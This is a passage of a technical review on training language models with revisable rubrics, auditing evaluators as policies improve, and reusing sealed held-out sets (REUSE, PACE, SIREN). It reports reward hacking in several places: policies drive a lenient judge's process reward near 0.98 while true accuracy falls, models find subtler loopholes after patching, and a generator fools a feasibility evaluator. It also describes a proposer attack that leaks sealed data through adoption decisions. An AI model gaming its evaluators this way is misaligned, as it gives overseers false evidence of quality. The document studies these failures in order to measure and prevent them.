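- For open-ended tasks, it rewards answers from which a small model can recover facts in the reference answer.

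The headline gain is 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical abstracts. The comparison there is with GRPO on a fixed rubric. Fan and Yoon also tested three other training algorithms, and the best of these came close to MetaRubric:

| PubMedQA accuracy | GRPO, fixed rubric | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
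| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

The test has 500 questions, so the difference for Qwen3-8B is one question. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, MetaRubric beat GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but with Qwen3-4B another algorithm did slightly better than MetaRubric.

When Fan and Yoon froze the rubric's wording and weights and kept the rest of the method, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell by 3.17 points to 9.85 on HealthBench-Hard, and by 4.40 points to 21.95 on a set of questions about dental X-rays. Plain GRPO scored higher on both, at 10.56 and 23.18. Revision therefore seems to matter a good deal within this method, and the other components did not help without it. But Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once, so differences of about a point may be noise.

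When Fan and Yoon retrained the policy on the final rubric alone, it recovered only 5.0% of the full method's gain over the untrained model on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on the dental questions. On both, it did worse than a policy trained with GRPO on the fixed initial rubric. A developer who revises a rubric throughout a run therefore can't assume that the last version is the best one for training the next model.

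This result doesn't show that the final rubric describes good answers less accurately. A rubric can measure answers accurately and still work poorly for training, for instance if the policy initially fails most of the criteria and so gets no signal from them. The result also doesn't show whether revision reduced exploitation, since Fan and Yoon mainly compare final scores. Testing that would require repeating the deletion test with the revised criteria, or using the three-model panel to track a policy trained with revision.

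### Who judged the final policy?

A gain is more convincing if whoever or whatever judged the final policy had no part in the revisions.

| Result | Source of the revisions | Judge of the final policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf and colleagues, four rounds | Gold model's labels | The same gold model |
| OnlineRubrics, held-out rubric scores | o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, also the training judge |
| OnlineRubrics, win rates on its own test prompts | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
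| OnlineRubrics, GPQA and GSM8K | o3-mini | Answer keys |
| RACE, eight benchmarks | The trained model, rewarded using a frozen judge | Answer keys and program tests |
| MetaRubric, PubMedQA | GPT-5.4-mini | Answer key |
| MetaRubric, HealthBench-Hard | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, using the gold model twice is legitimate because its score defines quality. The OnlineRubrics scores on held-out rubrics are more doubtful. The criteria were the original human ones, but a policy that had learned which phrases GPT-4.1-mini wrongly credits would benefit from those phrases again in the test. Testing with a different judge model removes errors peculiar to the training judge, but not errors both models share. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini may well share some because they come from the same company.

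Benchmarks with answer keys are the hardest to exploit, and the gains on them are mostly small. They are about 2 points or less for OnlineRubrics, for RACE over the best fixed-rubric method, and for MetaRubric over the best alternative algorithm. But people write rubrics mainly for tasks that have no answer key, so these benchmarks may miss what revision improves. A blind human comparison by Tian and colleagues favored the policy trained with revisions, and that kind of test is closer to the purpose of a rubric.

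### Evidence that exploitation continues

An evaluator that examines a policy's reasoning can be as easy to exploit as one that examines its answers. *AdaptEvo* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained models to label posts under written moderation rules. A judge set the process reward by assessing how the model gathered evidence and applied the rules, while the outcome reward measured agreement with a human reviewer's label. In a run with Kimi-K3 as the judge and a simplified rubric, the process reward rose to nearly 0.98 while the outcome reward fell from 0.615 to 0.464. In a run with a different judge, the process reward also approached 0.98 and the outcome reward fell from 0.569 to 0.455.

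A second Kimi-K3 run improved on both measures, so the judge model alone didn't determine the result. The runs started from different policies and used different rubrics, so it is hard to isolate the cause. The rubric also seems to have stayed the same within each run. The evidence therefore shows that a lenient rubric encourages exploitation, but not that revising the rubric fails to stop it. This is still relevant to revision because developers sometimes simplify a rubric to make it cheaper or easier to apply.

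*AdaptEvo* also tested a revised rubric. After the first stage of training, the team removed checks that nearly every output passed and added ones that reliably distinguished between outputs across repeated assessments by the judge. A second stage with the new rubric raised exact-label accuracy from 59.1% to 61.9% on posts from the training period. On later posts, under changed moderation rules, it rose from 58.6% to 59.5%, while accuracy on the simpler question of whether a post broke any rule fell from 69.7% to 69.5%. These scores measure agreement with human labels, so the policy can't have raised them by fooling the process judge. But the second stage also added more training, which may account for the gain.

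Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied repeated patching in simulated institutions. After each round, they added rules to close every loophole the model had exploited. The model moved on to subtler loopholes, and the cycle of patching and exploitation did not settle. The set-up encouraged this by giving extra reward to outputs that beat the best result so far. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the outcomes and checked loopholes against known ones, so its mistakes could affect both training and evaluation.

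### Is exploitation inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that patching can never end exploitation. They adapt a result from economics: workers who do several tasks neglect the ones that their employer can't measure. In their model, an output has N qualities, and quality i has a true value w_i. The policy divides a limited amount of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The evaluator covers only K of them and gives each covered quality a reward weight r_i. The policy then behaves as if quality i had the weight

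- λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i if the evaluator covers it
- (1 − λ)·w_i if it does not

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the reward drives the policy's behavior, as opposed to the true goal. Every covered quality gets more than (1 − λ) times its true value, and every other quality gets exactly (1 − λ) times. Effort therefore moves away from what the evaluator leaves out, and the output is worse than the best that the policy could produce with the same effort.

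Wang and Huang's second result concerns AI agents that use tools. If pairs of tools interact, the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. They conclude that the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed share of its qualities uncovered.

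The first result follows from the formula, but the formula assumes more than the stated axioms. Under one axiom, the evaluator produces fewer numbers than there are qualities, but it can compute them in any way. An evaluator that returned the single number Σ w_i·q_i, where q_i is the level of quality i, would satisfy this axiom and cause no distortion. The distortion comes from the added assumption that the evaluator reads some qualities and ignores the others. A judge asked for an overall opinion may respond to all of them, though not with the right weights.

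The formula also assumes that, apart from the reward, the policy already weights every quality in the right proportion. The model therefore predicts ideal behavior when there is no evaluator (K = 0). This prediction fits poorly with a policy that learns what people want partly from the reward. It also undermines the second result, because the proof relies on distortion growing as coverage shrinks, and the first result does not establish this.

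In an invented example, 100 qualities are equally valuable, each rises with the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. The table gives total quality as a percentage of the best possible.

| Qualities covered | Reward weight of 1 on each covered quality | Total reward weight of 100, shared equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.5% | 19.7% |
| 33 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 90 | 98.8% | 98.6% |
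| 100 | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, distortion is worst when the evaluator covers about a third of the qualities and nearly vanishes when it covers only one quality, so the claim that distortion keeps growing as coverage shrinks is false there. The claim holds in the last column, where a narrower evaluator concentrates the same total reward on fewer qualities. Rubric scores resemble the last column because developers usually divide them by the total weight.

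The last column also gives a reason to revise. Wang and Huang compare the policy with an ideal one, but a developer deciding whether to add criteria needs to compare it with the policy that the old rubric would produce. Extending the rubric from 50 qualities to 90 raises the result from 89.4% to 98.6%, even though the policy still neglects the remaining ten. The calculation assumes that the new criteria describe real qualities and that the judge measures them correctly. Vacuous credit, where the judge gives credit for content that isn't there, breaks the second assumption, and adding criteria does not fix the judge.

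## Can fresh policy outputs show that an evaluator has got worse?

If adding criteria doesn't fix an evaluator that gives undeserved credit, developers need to notice when it stops working. They can sample new outputs from the current policy, determine which ones succeeded at the task, and measure how well the evaluator's scores separate successes from failures. If the separation has got worse, they retrain or rewrite the evaluator using the new outputs. Using fresh outputs on fresh prompts keeps inflation out of the result, but the check can still mislead, in particular when the policy has improved.

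Current outputs are worth checking because a fixed evaluator can become less reliable as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic evaluators and found that almost all reported error rates came from fixed sets of outputs. They cite one evaluator that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge answers written by the same 15 models, without seeing the correct answers. The judges caught a smaller share of the errors when a stronger model had written the answers.

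Some training methods routinely refit the evaluator to current outputs. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) alternates between updating the policy and refitting a critic, a network that predicts the reward, to new outputs with verified results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, instead froze a critic that predicts whether a math solution will be correct, and used it as the reward for about 300 steps. They compared its scores with actual correctness at different stages of training. Its accuracy showed no significant trend in the stable runs. It declined significantly in only one run, where solutions almost never reached an end, and Li and colleagues attribute that decline to the unfamiliar outputs rather than to the critic.

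Both critics predict overall success, so overall success is the right standard for them. A rubric criterion covers only one part of success, so judging it against overall success can be badly misleading.

### Two kinds of failure

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers a task in which an output succeeds only if it meets two conditions, F and M. For a math problem, F could be that the final answer is in the required format and M that it is correct. The evaluator judges only F, but the developer compares its scores with overall success.

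The measure of separation between successes and failures is *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

Some failures fail F. The rest satisfy F and fail only M, and q is their share of all failures. A randomly drawn failure therefore fails F with probability 1 − q, which gives

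AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

A_own is the AUC for successes against only the failures that do not satisfy F, which the evaluator is supposed to catch. A_cross is the AUC for successes against only the failures that satisfy F. An evaluator of F should not be expected to score these failures below the successes.

An evaluator that judges F perfectly gives 1 to every output that satisfies F and 0 to the rest. It scores every success above every output that fails F, so A_own = 1. It ties every success with every failure that satisfies F, so A_cross = 1/2. Its AUC is therefore (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2. This is 0.92 when q = 0.16 and 0.515, barely better than chance, when q = 0.97, although the evaluator judges F perfectly in both cases.

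Training raises q whenever the policy learns F faster than M. This can easily happen in rubric training, because the policy often learns to meet a criterion on every output. A developer with a pass-or-fail judge might track the share of failures that the judge rejects, which falls even faster. A perfect judge of F rejects 1 − q of all failures, so this share would drop from 84% to 3% over the same range.

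### Two training runs

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this fall in two tasks. In the first, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model designed small 3D-printed rocket engines. A design met F if it was printable and fit the available space, and met M if its mass was close to a target. A simulator supplied exact labels for both. The second task was solving the math problems in GSM8K. A solution met F if its final answer was in a box, and met M if that answer was correct. They trained the policies with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

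| | Outputs that succeed | Outputs that satisfy F | q | AUC against success | A_own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engines, before training | 2.6% | 26% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Engines, after | 9.5% | 87% | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Math, before training | 30% | 42% | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| Math, after | 65% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.995 |

Both evaluators were still very good at catching failures of F, but few such failures remained. A developer who saw only the AUC would therefore conclude that both had become useless.

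A low AUC can also mean that the evaluator has failed. In another experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński trained a different kind of design generator directly against the engine evaluator. The evaluator gave the resulting designs a 0.9999 probability of being feasible, but only 1.8% of them were. The AUC alone isn't enough to distinguish this case from the harmless one.

### When the AUC gives no information

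Knowing q helps only up to a point. A_cross can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the formula gives a range for A_own, from (AUC − q)/(1 − q) to AUC/(1 − q), cut off at 0 and 1. With an AUC of 0.92 and q = 0.16, A_own must be at least 0.90. With an AUC of 0.53 and q = 0.97, it could be anything from 0 to 1. The AUC gives no information about A_own whenever

q ≥ max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

At high q, we can't solve for A_own by assuming that A_cross is close to one half either. In the second example, A_own could still have any value even if we knew that A_cross was between 0.45 and 0.55.

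### When a worse evaluator gets the higher AUC

Developers might also use the check to choose between two evaluators. Suppose the first has a higher A_own, by Δ_own, while the second has a higher A_cross, by Δ_cross, perhaps because it has picked up some information about M. The second gets the higher AUC if q · Δ_cross is greater than (1 − q) · Δ_own, which happens when

q > q* = Δ_own / (Δ_own + Δ_cross)

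The evaluator with the highest possible AUC is the best predictor of overall success, so it marks down outputs that fail M even when they satisfy F. To detect this, Cieślak and Łubiński also report a measure, here called the *F-AUC*, that compares all outputs that satisfy F with all those that fail it, whether or not they succeed overall. A_own can miss the problem because it leaves out outputs that satisfy F but fail M.

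In a larger set of engine runs, the trained evaluator had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519. Compared with a perfect evaluator, this gives q* = 0.034/(0.034 + 0.019) = 0.64. The actual q was 0.97, above this threshold, and the check ranked the perfect evaluator lower, at 0.515 against 0.532. In the GSM8K control, the trained evaluator's A_cross was 0.489, below one half, so it had no advantage to offset its lower A_own. The formula therefore predicts no reversal, and the perfect evaluator stayed ahead, at 0.518 against 0.506. The differences in both tasks are small, and Cieślak and Łubiński made these comparisons after they knew the training results.

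The reversal was much larger in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people have labelled with emotions. F was the absence of annoyance, M was the absence of gratitude, and q was 0.522. A simple word-count classifier trained to judge F had an F-AUC of 0.679 but an AUC of 0.442 against overall success. Its A_cross was 0.238, presumably because grateful comments look even less annoyed than neutral ones. Adding the score of a second classifier, trained on M, lowered the F-AUC to 0.570 but raised the AUC against success to 0.681, so the check strongly favored the worse judge of annoyance.

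This shows that a large reversal can occur with human labels, but not how common it is. Cieślak and Łubiński chose gratitude after scanning the other emotions for a clear example. With their original choice, disapproval, the two scorers were nearly tied. The comments also came from a fixed data set, so no policy had changed the mix of failures.

### What happens after a refresh

A misleading check is most harmful when a developer acts on it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with two policies, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, which wrote signal-processing pipelines for finding heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. F required a valid pipeline within limits on delay, computation and memory, and M required it to find the heartbeats accurately.

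For each policy, they trained two evaluators of F on outputs from before DPO, one a small neural network and the other a set of decision trees. All four had an F-AUC of 1.000. They then refreshed each evaluator on outputs from after DPO, in three ways:

- with the new outputs, labelled by overall success
- with the new outputs, labelled by F
- with the new outputs and an equal number of old ones, all labelled by F

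They used recordings from half of the test subjects for the refresh and from the other half for the evaluation, and repeated this with ten random splits. They measured F-AUC on the original policy's outputs, which still included plenty of failures of F.

| Policy and evaluator | Change in the check's AUC, success labels | Change in F-AUC, success labels | Change in F-AUC, F labels | Change in F-AUC, F labels and old outputs |
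| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, trees | −0.050 | −0.433 | −0.235 | 0.000 |
| Llama, neural network | +0.105 | −0.117 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Phi, trees | −0.012 | −0.481 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Phi, neural network | +0.042 | −0.091 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

Refreshing with success labels made all four evaluators worse at judging F. On outputs from a third model, Gemma, which had no part in the refresh, F-AUC fell by 0.29 to 0.51. The evaluators' selections also got worse. When an evaluator screened 16 pipelines per request, the share of selected pipelines that broke a limit rose by 1 to 6 percentage points from about 15%, and the share that succeeded overall fell by 2 to 6 points. Most of the initial 15% was unavoidable because some requests had no valid candidate.

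The check did not reliably detect this damage. Its AUC rose in two of the four settings and fell in the other two. Cieślak and Łubiński had recorded six predictions before the main run, three of them informed by a pilot, and five were correct. They had wrongly predicted that the refresh would raise the check's AUC by at least 0.05 for both Phi evaluators.

They also calculated that a rule that automatically refreshed an evaluator with success labels whenever the check's AUC fell by 0.05 would have replaced all four evaluators, lowering their average F-AUC from 1.000 to 0.719. Requiring a fall of 0.25 would have replaced only one, but the average would still have dropped to 0.880. A rule based on F-AUC, measured on a fixed reference set, would have replaced none of them.

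### Wrong labels and missing failures

Refreshing the evaluator on current outputs can do harm in two ways. First, the evaluator learns from success labels to give low scores to outputs that satisfy F but fail M. Second, if the policy now almost always satisfies F, the new data contain few examples of outputs that fail F, even if every label is correct.

The ECG policies had lost many of those examples. A group of outputs is usable if it includes both successes and failures. After DPO, the share of usable groups with no failure of F rose from 13% to 100% for Llama and from 36% to 64–72% for Phi. Yet refreshing with correct F labels did serious harm in only one of the four settings, so an evaluator doesn't always get worse at detecting failures that are missing from the outputs used to refresh it.

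Wrong labels also did less harm when failures were plentiful. Evaluators trained from scratch on the original policy's outputs, with success labels, had F-AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97. Existing evaluators refreshed on the trained policy's outputs, with the same kind of label, had F-AUCs of 0.52 to 0.91. The comparison is rough because the first group was new and the second was updated, but it suggests that wrong labels and a shortage of failures make each other worse.

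A second GoEmotions experiment isolated the effect of missing failures by keeping the F labels correct throughout:

| Training data for the annoyance classifier | F-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All comments without annoyance, plus 8 annoyed ones | 0.545 |
| The same, plus 80 random comments | 0.550 |
| The same, plus 80 annoyed comments | 0.606 |
| All comments, including all 303 annoyed ones | 0.679 |

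On average, only about four of the 80 random comments were annoyed. A random sample would need about 1,400 comments to include 80 annoyed ones, so saving failures when they occur takes much less work.

Cieślak and Łubiński retrained small classifiers, but a similar problem could arise when a language model rewrites a rubric. If every current output satisfies a criterion, a language model that sees only those outputs has no examples of what the criterion prevents. The criterion may then look safe to loosen or delete, although the policy could start failing it again once meeting it no longer earns reward.

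### Checking a criterion on its own failures

Developers can address this by labeling each criterion directly and keeping old failures in both the audit and the refresh data. With trusted labels for F, they can compute the F-AUC without the mixture formula. Fan and Yoon's test for accepting a reworded criterion already compares verdicts on the criterion itself, though 20 cases from a policy that nearly always meets the criterion would include few failures.

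A developer who labels only current outputs must label more failures as q rises. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the number needed to estimate A_own to within ε grows in proportion to 1/(ε²(1 − q)). For one evaluator in the ECG study, labelling 100 random failures gave a typical error of about 0.02 when q was 0, and 0.10 when q was 0.95. At q = 0.99, more than a third of such samples contained no failure of F, which made an estimate impossible. A saved set of labelled failures avoids this problem because its size doesn't depend on how good the policy has become.

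The AUC and q measured at two points in training give two equations that can be solved for A_own and A_cross without the extra labels, but only if A_own and A_cross stayed the same between those points. Training doesn't guarantee this. In one engine experiment, A_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821 when the requirements went beyond the range used in training. Mixing saved failures in two known proportions avoids this problem because the outputs stay fixed.

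Cieślak and Łubiński point out that the parts of this loop are all in use, including separate judgments for each criterion, criteria that the policy comes to satisfy completely, and reward models retrained on recent outputs. They do not claim that any deployed system runs the exact loop of checking one criterion against overall success and refreshing when the AUC falls. They did not test the refresh on a language-model judge or during online reinforcement learning. In the ECG study, F was also a fixed resource limit that a program could check exactly.

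Rubric criteria are usually less clear-cut, which makes trusted labels harder to get. The training judge can't supply them, because the audit would then miss the errors that the policy exploits. Old failures also miss the newest of these errors, because they date from before the policy learned to exploit them. The audit set therefore also needs recent outputs that the judge credited, labeled by people or another source that the policy has not trained against.

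## What can a held-out set certify, and how often can it be used?

Labels that no policy has trained against are expensive, so a team that has collected some will want to use them to check more than one revision of the evaluator. How many revisions it can check depends on how much each check reveals about the set. A held-out set is *sealed* if the people and programs that revise the evaluator or train the policy never see its contents, although they may learn some results from it.

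### A set opened once

The simplest safeguard is to use a sealed set for a single comparison. The developer runs the old and new policies on the same n prompts, scores both with the same evaluator, and averages the differences. With pass-or-fail scores, this average has a standard error of

√( (d − Δ²) / n )

where d is the share of prompts on which the two policies get different results, and Δ is the true difference in their pass rates. If the policies differ on 20% of 1,000 prompts and the new one is 5 points better, the standard error is 1.4 points. Testing them on two separate sets of 1,000, with pass rates of 60% and 65%, would give 2.2 points. Pairing helps because prompts that both policies pass or both fail add no noise.

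At the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 620 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point gain, and about 3,900 for a 2-point gain with the same disagreement. Testing each of twenty revisions on a new set would take about 12,400 prompts for the 5-point gain or 78,000 for the 2-point gain. Few teams could pay people to judge the outputs for that many prompts.

A single check at the end requires far fewer scored answers. For their instruction-rewriting loops, Hu and Tang used 64 unused items to score the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 generations. In 151 runs with 16-item selection sets, the loop's own score overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average. The 64-item check removed this bias and cut the root-mean-square error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 scored answers, a tenth of the number the loop used to choose candidates.

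The average real gain in those runs was 6.2 points, so 64 items is often too few to distinguish a typical gain from none. A large reused set can also be more accurate than a small unused one. When the loop selected on 256 items, its score on those items had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the check on 64 unused items.

### Counting what can leak

A developer who gets a disappointing result will usually revise again, and the next version then depends on the set. The possible harm is small if the result carried little information. Suppose that whatever leaves the set has to be one of M possible messages, fixed in advance. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* gives a short argument, which goes back to Dwork and colleagues, for how far the sealed score can then be off:

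1. Treat the development data and all other random choices as fixed. For each message, there is then one system that the developer would build after receiving it, so there are at most M systems.
2. Anyone could in principle list these M systems before drawing the sealed data, so none of them depends on it.
3. The bound for questions fixed in advance therefore applies, with M systems in place of k questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every system's average score on n sealed items is within ε of its population mean, where

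ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

The system the developer builds is one of the M, so the bound covers it no matter how cleverly they used the message.

Fifty yes-or-no answers can form 2⁵⁰ different sequences. With 5,000 items and δ = 0.05, the error is then at most 6.2 points. Fifty scores reported to three decimal places can form about 1,000⁵⁰ sequences, which raises the bound to 19 points.

### The Ladder

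The bound becomes tighter if most answers give no new information. Blum and Hardt used this principle to design the Ladder for competition leaderboards. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant doesn't learn how close the attempt came.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements. We can record everything released over k submissions by listing when each improvement happened and the new score, which takes roughly (1/η) · log(k/η) bits. A smaller step η gives more precise scores but allows more improvements, and so more leakage. With the best choice of η, the Ladder's error bound is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound barely changes with a hundred times as many submissions, whereas the worst-case error of a leaderboard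 that releases every score can become ten times as large, because it grows with √k.

The Ladder has a weaker guarantee than the methods limited by the n² barrier. It keeps the best score so far accurate, but gives no estimate for a submission that doesn't beat that score. This is usually enough for a developer deciding whether to keep a revision. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, Blum and Hardt found no statistically significant difference between the Ladder's leaderboard and the ordinary one.

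The one-bit variant in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reveals only whether a new model beat the previous best. The first model always counts as an improvement, so at most C(T−1, j−1) sequences of answers can lead to the j-th improvement in T queries, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 5,000 items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the first model's score is accurate to within 2.4 points and the seventh improvement's to within 4.7, with 95% confidence that all the margins hold together. With 1,000 items, those margins are 5.3 and 10.5 points. There are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, but only the logarithm of that number enters the bound.

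For pass-or-fail scores far from 50%, a sharper inequality can roughly halve these widths. On the five classification tasks described earlier, it gave widths between 0.6 and 2.5 points. If a later model scores higher than an earlier one and their intervals don't overlap, the improvement is real at the stated confidence.

The guarantee accounts only for information that passes through the official channel. It does not cover what a language model memorized if the validation data was in its original training data. Agents in the experiments were therefore not allowed to use pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet. A public benchmark is a poor sealed set for the same reason, even if the developer never opens it.

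### REUSE

To accept or reject a revision, a developer needs only the difference between two systems, and a paired test can measure that more precisely than two separate scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* introduced a method called REUSE in September 2026 that combines paired tests with the counting argument. The sealed set must be independent of the starting system and of the development data. Each round then goes as follows:

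1. A proposer, such as a language model, offers up to K candidates to replace the current system. It may use development data and the outcomes of earlier rounds.
2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same n sealed items. It counts the candidate's wins (items that only the candidate passes) and its losses (items that only the current system passes).
3. It computes the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each win or loss, would land heads at least as often as the candidate won. This is a *sign test*. If the candidate is no better than the current system, each disagreement favors it with probability at most one half.
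4. A candidate passes if this probability is below a threshold. REUSE adopts the passing candidate with the largest measured gain.
5. The proposer learns which candidate REUSE adopted, if any, and nothing else.

The threshold has to allow for the proposer's use of earlier decisions. Suppose that REUSE has adopted p candidates before round t. Those adoptions could have happened in C(t−1, p) combinations of rounds, with K possible winners each time, which makes C(t−1, p) · K^p possible histories. Each history determines the current system and the K new candidates without any further reference to the sealed data. REUSE therefore treats every comparison under every history as a separate test fixed in advance, and gives each an error allowance of

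δ = α / [ t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

where α is the error allowance for the whole run. The first two factors in the denominator divide α among rounds and numbers of adoptions, and the rest divide each share equally among histories and candidates. All the allowances add up to at most α. With α = 0.05, the probability is at least 95% that every adoption in the entire run is a real improvement.

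The price is a higher bar for each revision. REUSE spends half of each allowance on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is then about

√( 2d · ln(2/δ) / n )

In round 20, for example, with three earlier adoptions and four candidates per round, there are 969 · 64 = 62,016 possible histories and four times as many comparisons, and δ is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹. With 20% disagreement, the smallest detectable gain is 10 points with 1,000 items and 3.2 points with 10,000. With 1,000 items, a candidate would have to win roughly 150 of about 200 disagreements, whereas an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would require 113.

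| Round | Earlier adoptions | Detectable gain, n = 1,000 | Detectable gain, n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.9 | 5.0 |

Adopting a revision uses up much more of the held-out set's value than rejecting one, which uses up little. Reusing the set still compares well with splitting the data. If a developer split 10,000 items into twenty fresh sets of 500 and divided the 5% error rate equally among all eighty comparisons, the smallest detectable gain would be about 8 points in every round.

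The threshold needs to rise after each adoption because adoption decisions alone, even without scores, can leak enough about the sealed data to mislead. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* describes a proposer that attaches a meaningless feature to each small genuine improvement. It sizes the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the sealed data happen to favor the feature. After enough adoptions, it combines all the favored features into one candidate with no real gain, which also passes. This is the majority-vote attack carried out with adoptions instead of scores. For a natural class of threshold rules, the attack succeeds if the threshold rises much more slowly with the number of adoptions than REUSE's does. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't by itself cover every pass-or-fail test.

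### REUSE in practice

The experiment had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, improve a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. A further 50,000 examples, which no method used, determined whether each adoption was a real improvement. The table shows total false adoptions over 30 runs and the average final gain in accuracy over the starting program.

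| Acceptance rule | False / all adoptions, n = 2,000 | Real gain, n = 2,000 | False / all adoptions, n = 10,000 | Real gain, n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest measured gain | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| Same, but building on any of the four best programs | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 59 / 410 | 6.85 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% shared among all 1,600 possible tests | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
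| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false adoptions, compared with 20.7% for the worst of the other rules. But dividing the 5% among all possible tests also eliminated false adoptions, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary.

With 2,000 items, REUSE gained much more than that simpler rule, probably because it first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and submitted only those that already looked clearly better. The other methods tested every candidate on the sealed set. In a follow-up with the same settings, REUSE consulted it only about four times per run. A variant of REUSE that used the sealed set in every round also made no false adoptions, but with 2,000 items it adopted only one candidate per run, down from 3.2. A developer can copy the screening without any new theory by searching on data that may be overfitted and saving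 the sealed set for the few revisions that survive.

REUSE can also compare the final system directly with the first one and give a lower bound on the total gain. With 2,000 items, it certified an average of 3.1 of the 7.0 points gained, and with 10,000 items, 5.3 of 7.2. In all 60 runs, the certified figure was below the gain measured on the 50,000 examples.

### Weaker guarantees: PACE and SIREN

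*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) offers a guarantee for each candidate instead of the whole run. It treats the test as a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1. Each time the candidate and the current system disagree, PACE stakes half its wealth on the candidate, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins from the start (1.5⁸ is 25.6). If the candidate is no better than the current system, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Because this limit holds however long the test runs, PACE can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

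If each test has a 5% chance of error, testing 100 useless candidates produces up to five false acceptances on average. The 5% is guaranteed only if the candidate does not depend on the items used to test it. Shawn reuses one set throughout the run and treats the effect of reuse as an empirical question. In the forest-cover experiment, the rule that imitates PACE applies a 5% test to each candidate. With 2,000 items, about 2% of its adoptions were false, so the rule worked fairly well in those runs even though the guarantee does not cover them.

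*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes SIREN, a method for reporting the result of a finished search. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a separate pool of items. SIREN splits the pool at random, uses one part to give each candidate a weight that rises with its score, and scores the weighted shortlist on the other part. It repeats this over many splits and averages the results. To estimate the uncertainty, it randomly reweights the items and recomputes an approximation of the average, without running the search again. The resulting interval accounts for noise in both the weights and the final scores. It describes the performance of a rule that picks a candidate at random using those weights, not the performance of the single winner. The interval is valid only for the frozen shortlist, because if the developer reads the report and resumes the search, the next shortlist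 will depend on the pool.

### Do stricter rules lead to better systems?

In the forest-cover experiment, the simplest rule made 75 false adoptions with 2,000 items but still did as well as REUSE by the end. Most of its mistakes must have done little harm, and later improvements made up for them. A rule that never adopts anything avoids false adoptions but makes no progress.

Hu and Tang tested stricter rules in the preregistered study described earlier. With 16 selection items, they compared three rules with greedy acceptance, which keeps whatever scores better:

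- A one-sided sign test at the 5% level gained 7.4 points less than greedy acceptance on TREC with the smaller model, and 12.3 points less with the larger one.
- Choosing a candidate on half of the items and confirming it on the other half gained 1.6 points less on average across the four settings, with a standard error of 1.2.
- A Bayesian rule that used a pilot study to estimate how often rewrites help gained 2.1 points less, with a standard error of 1.1.

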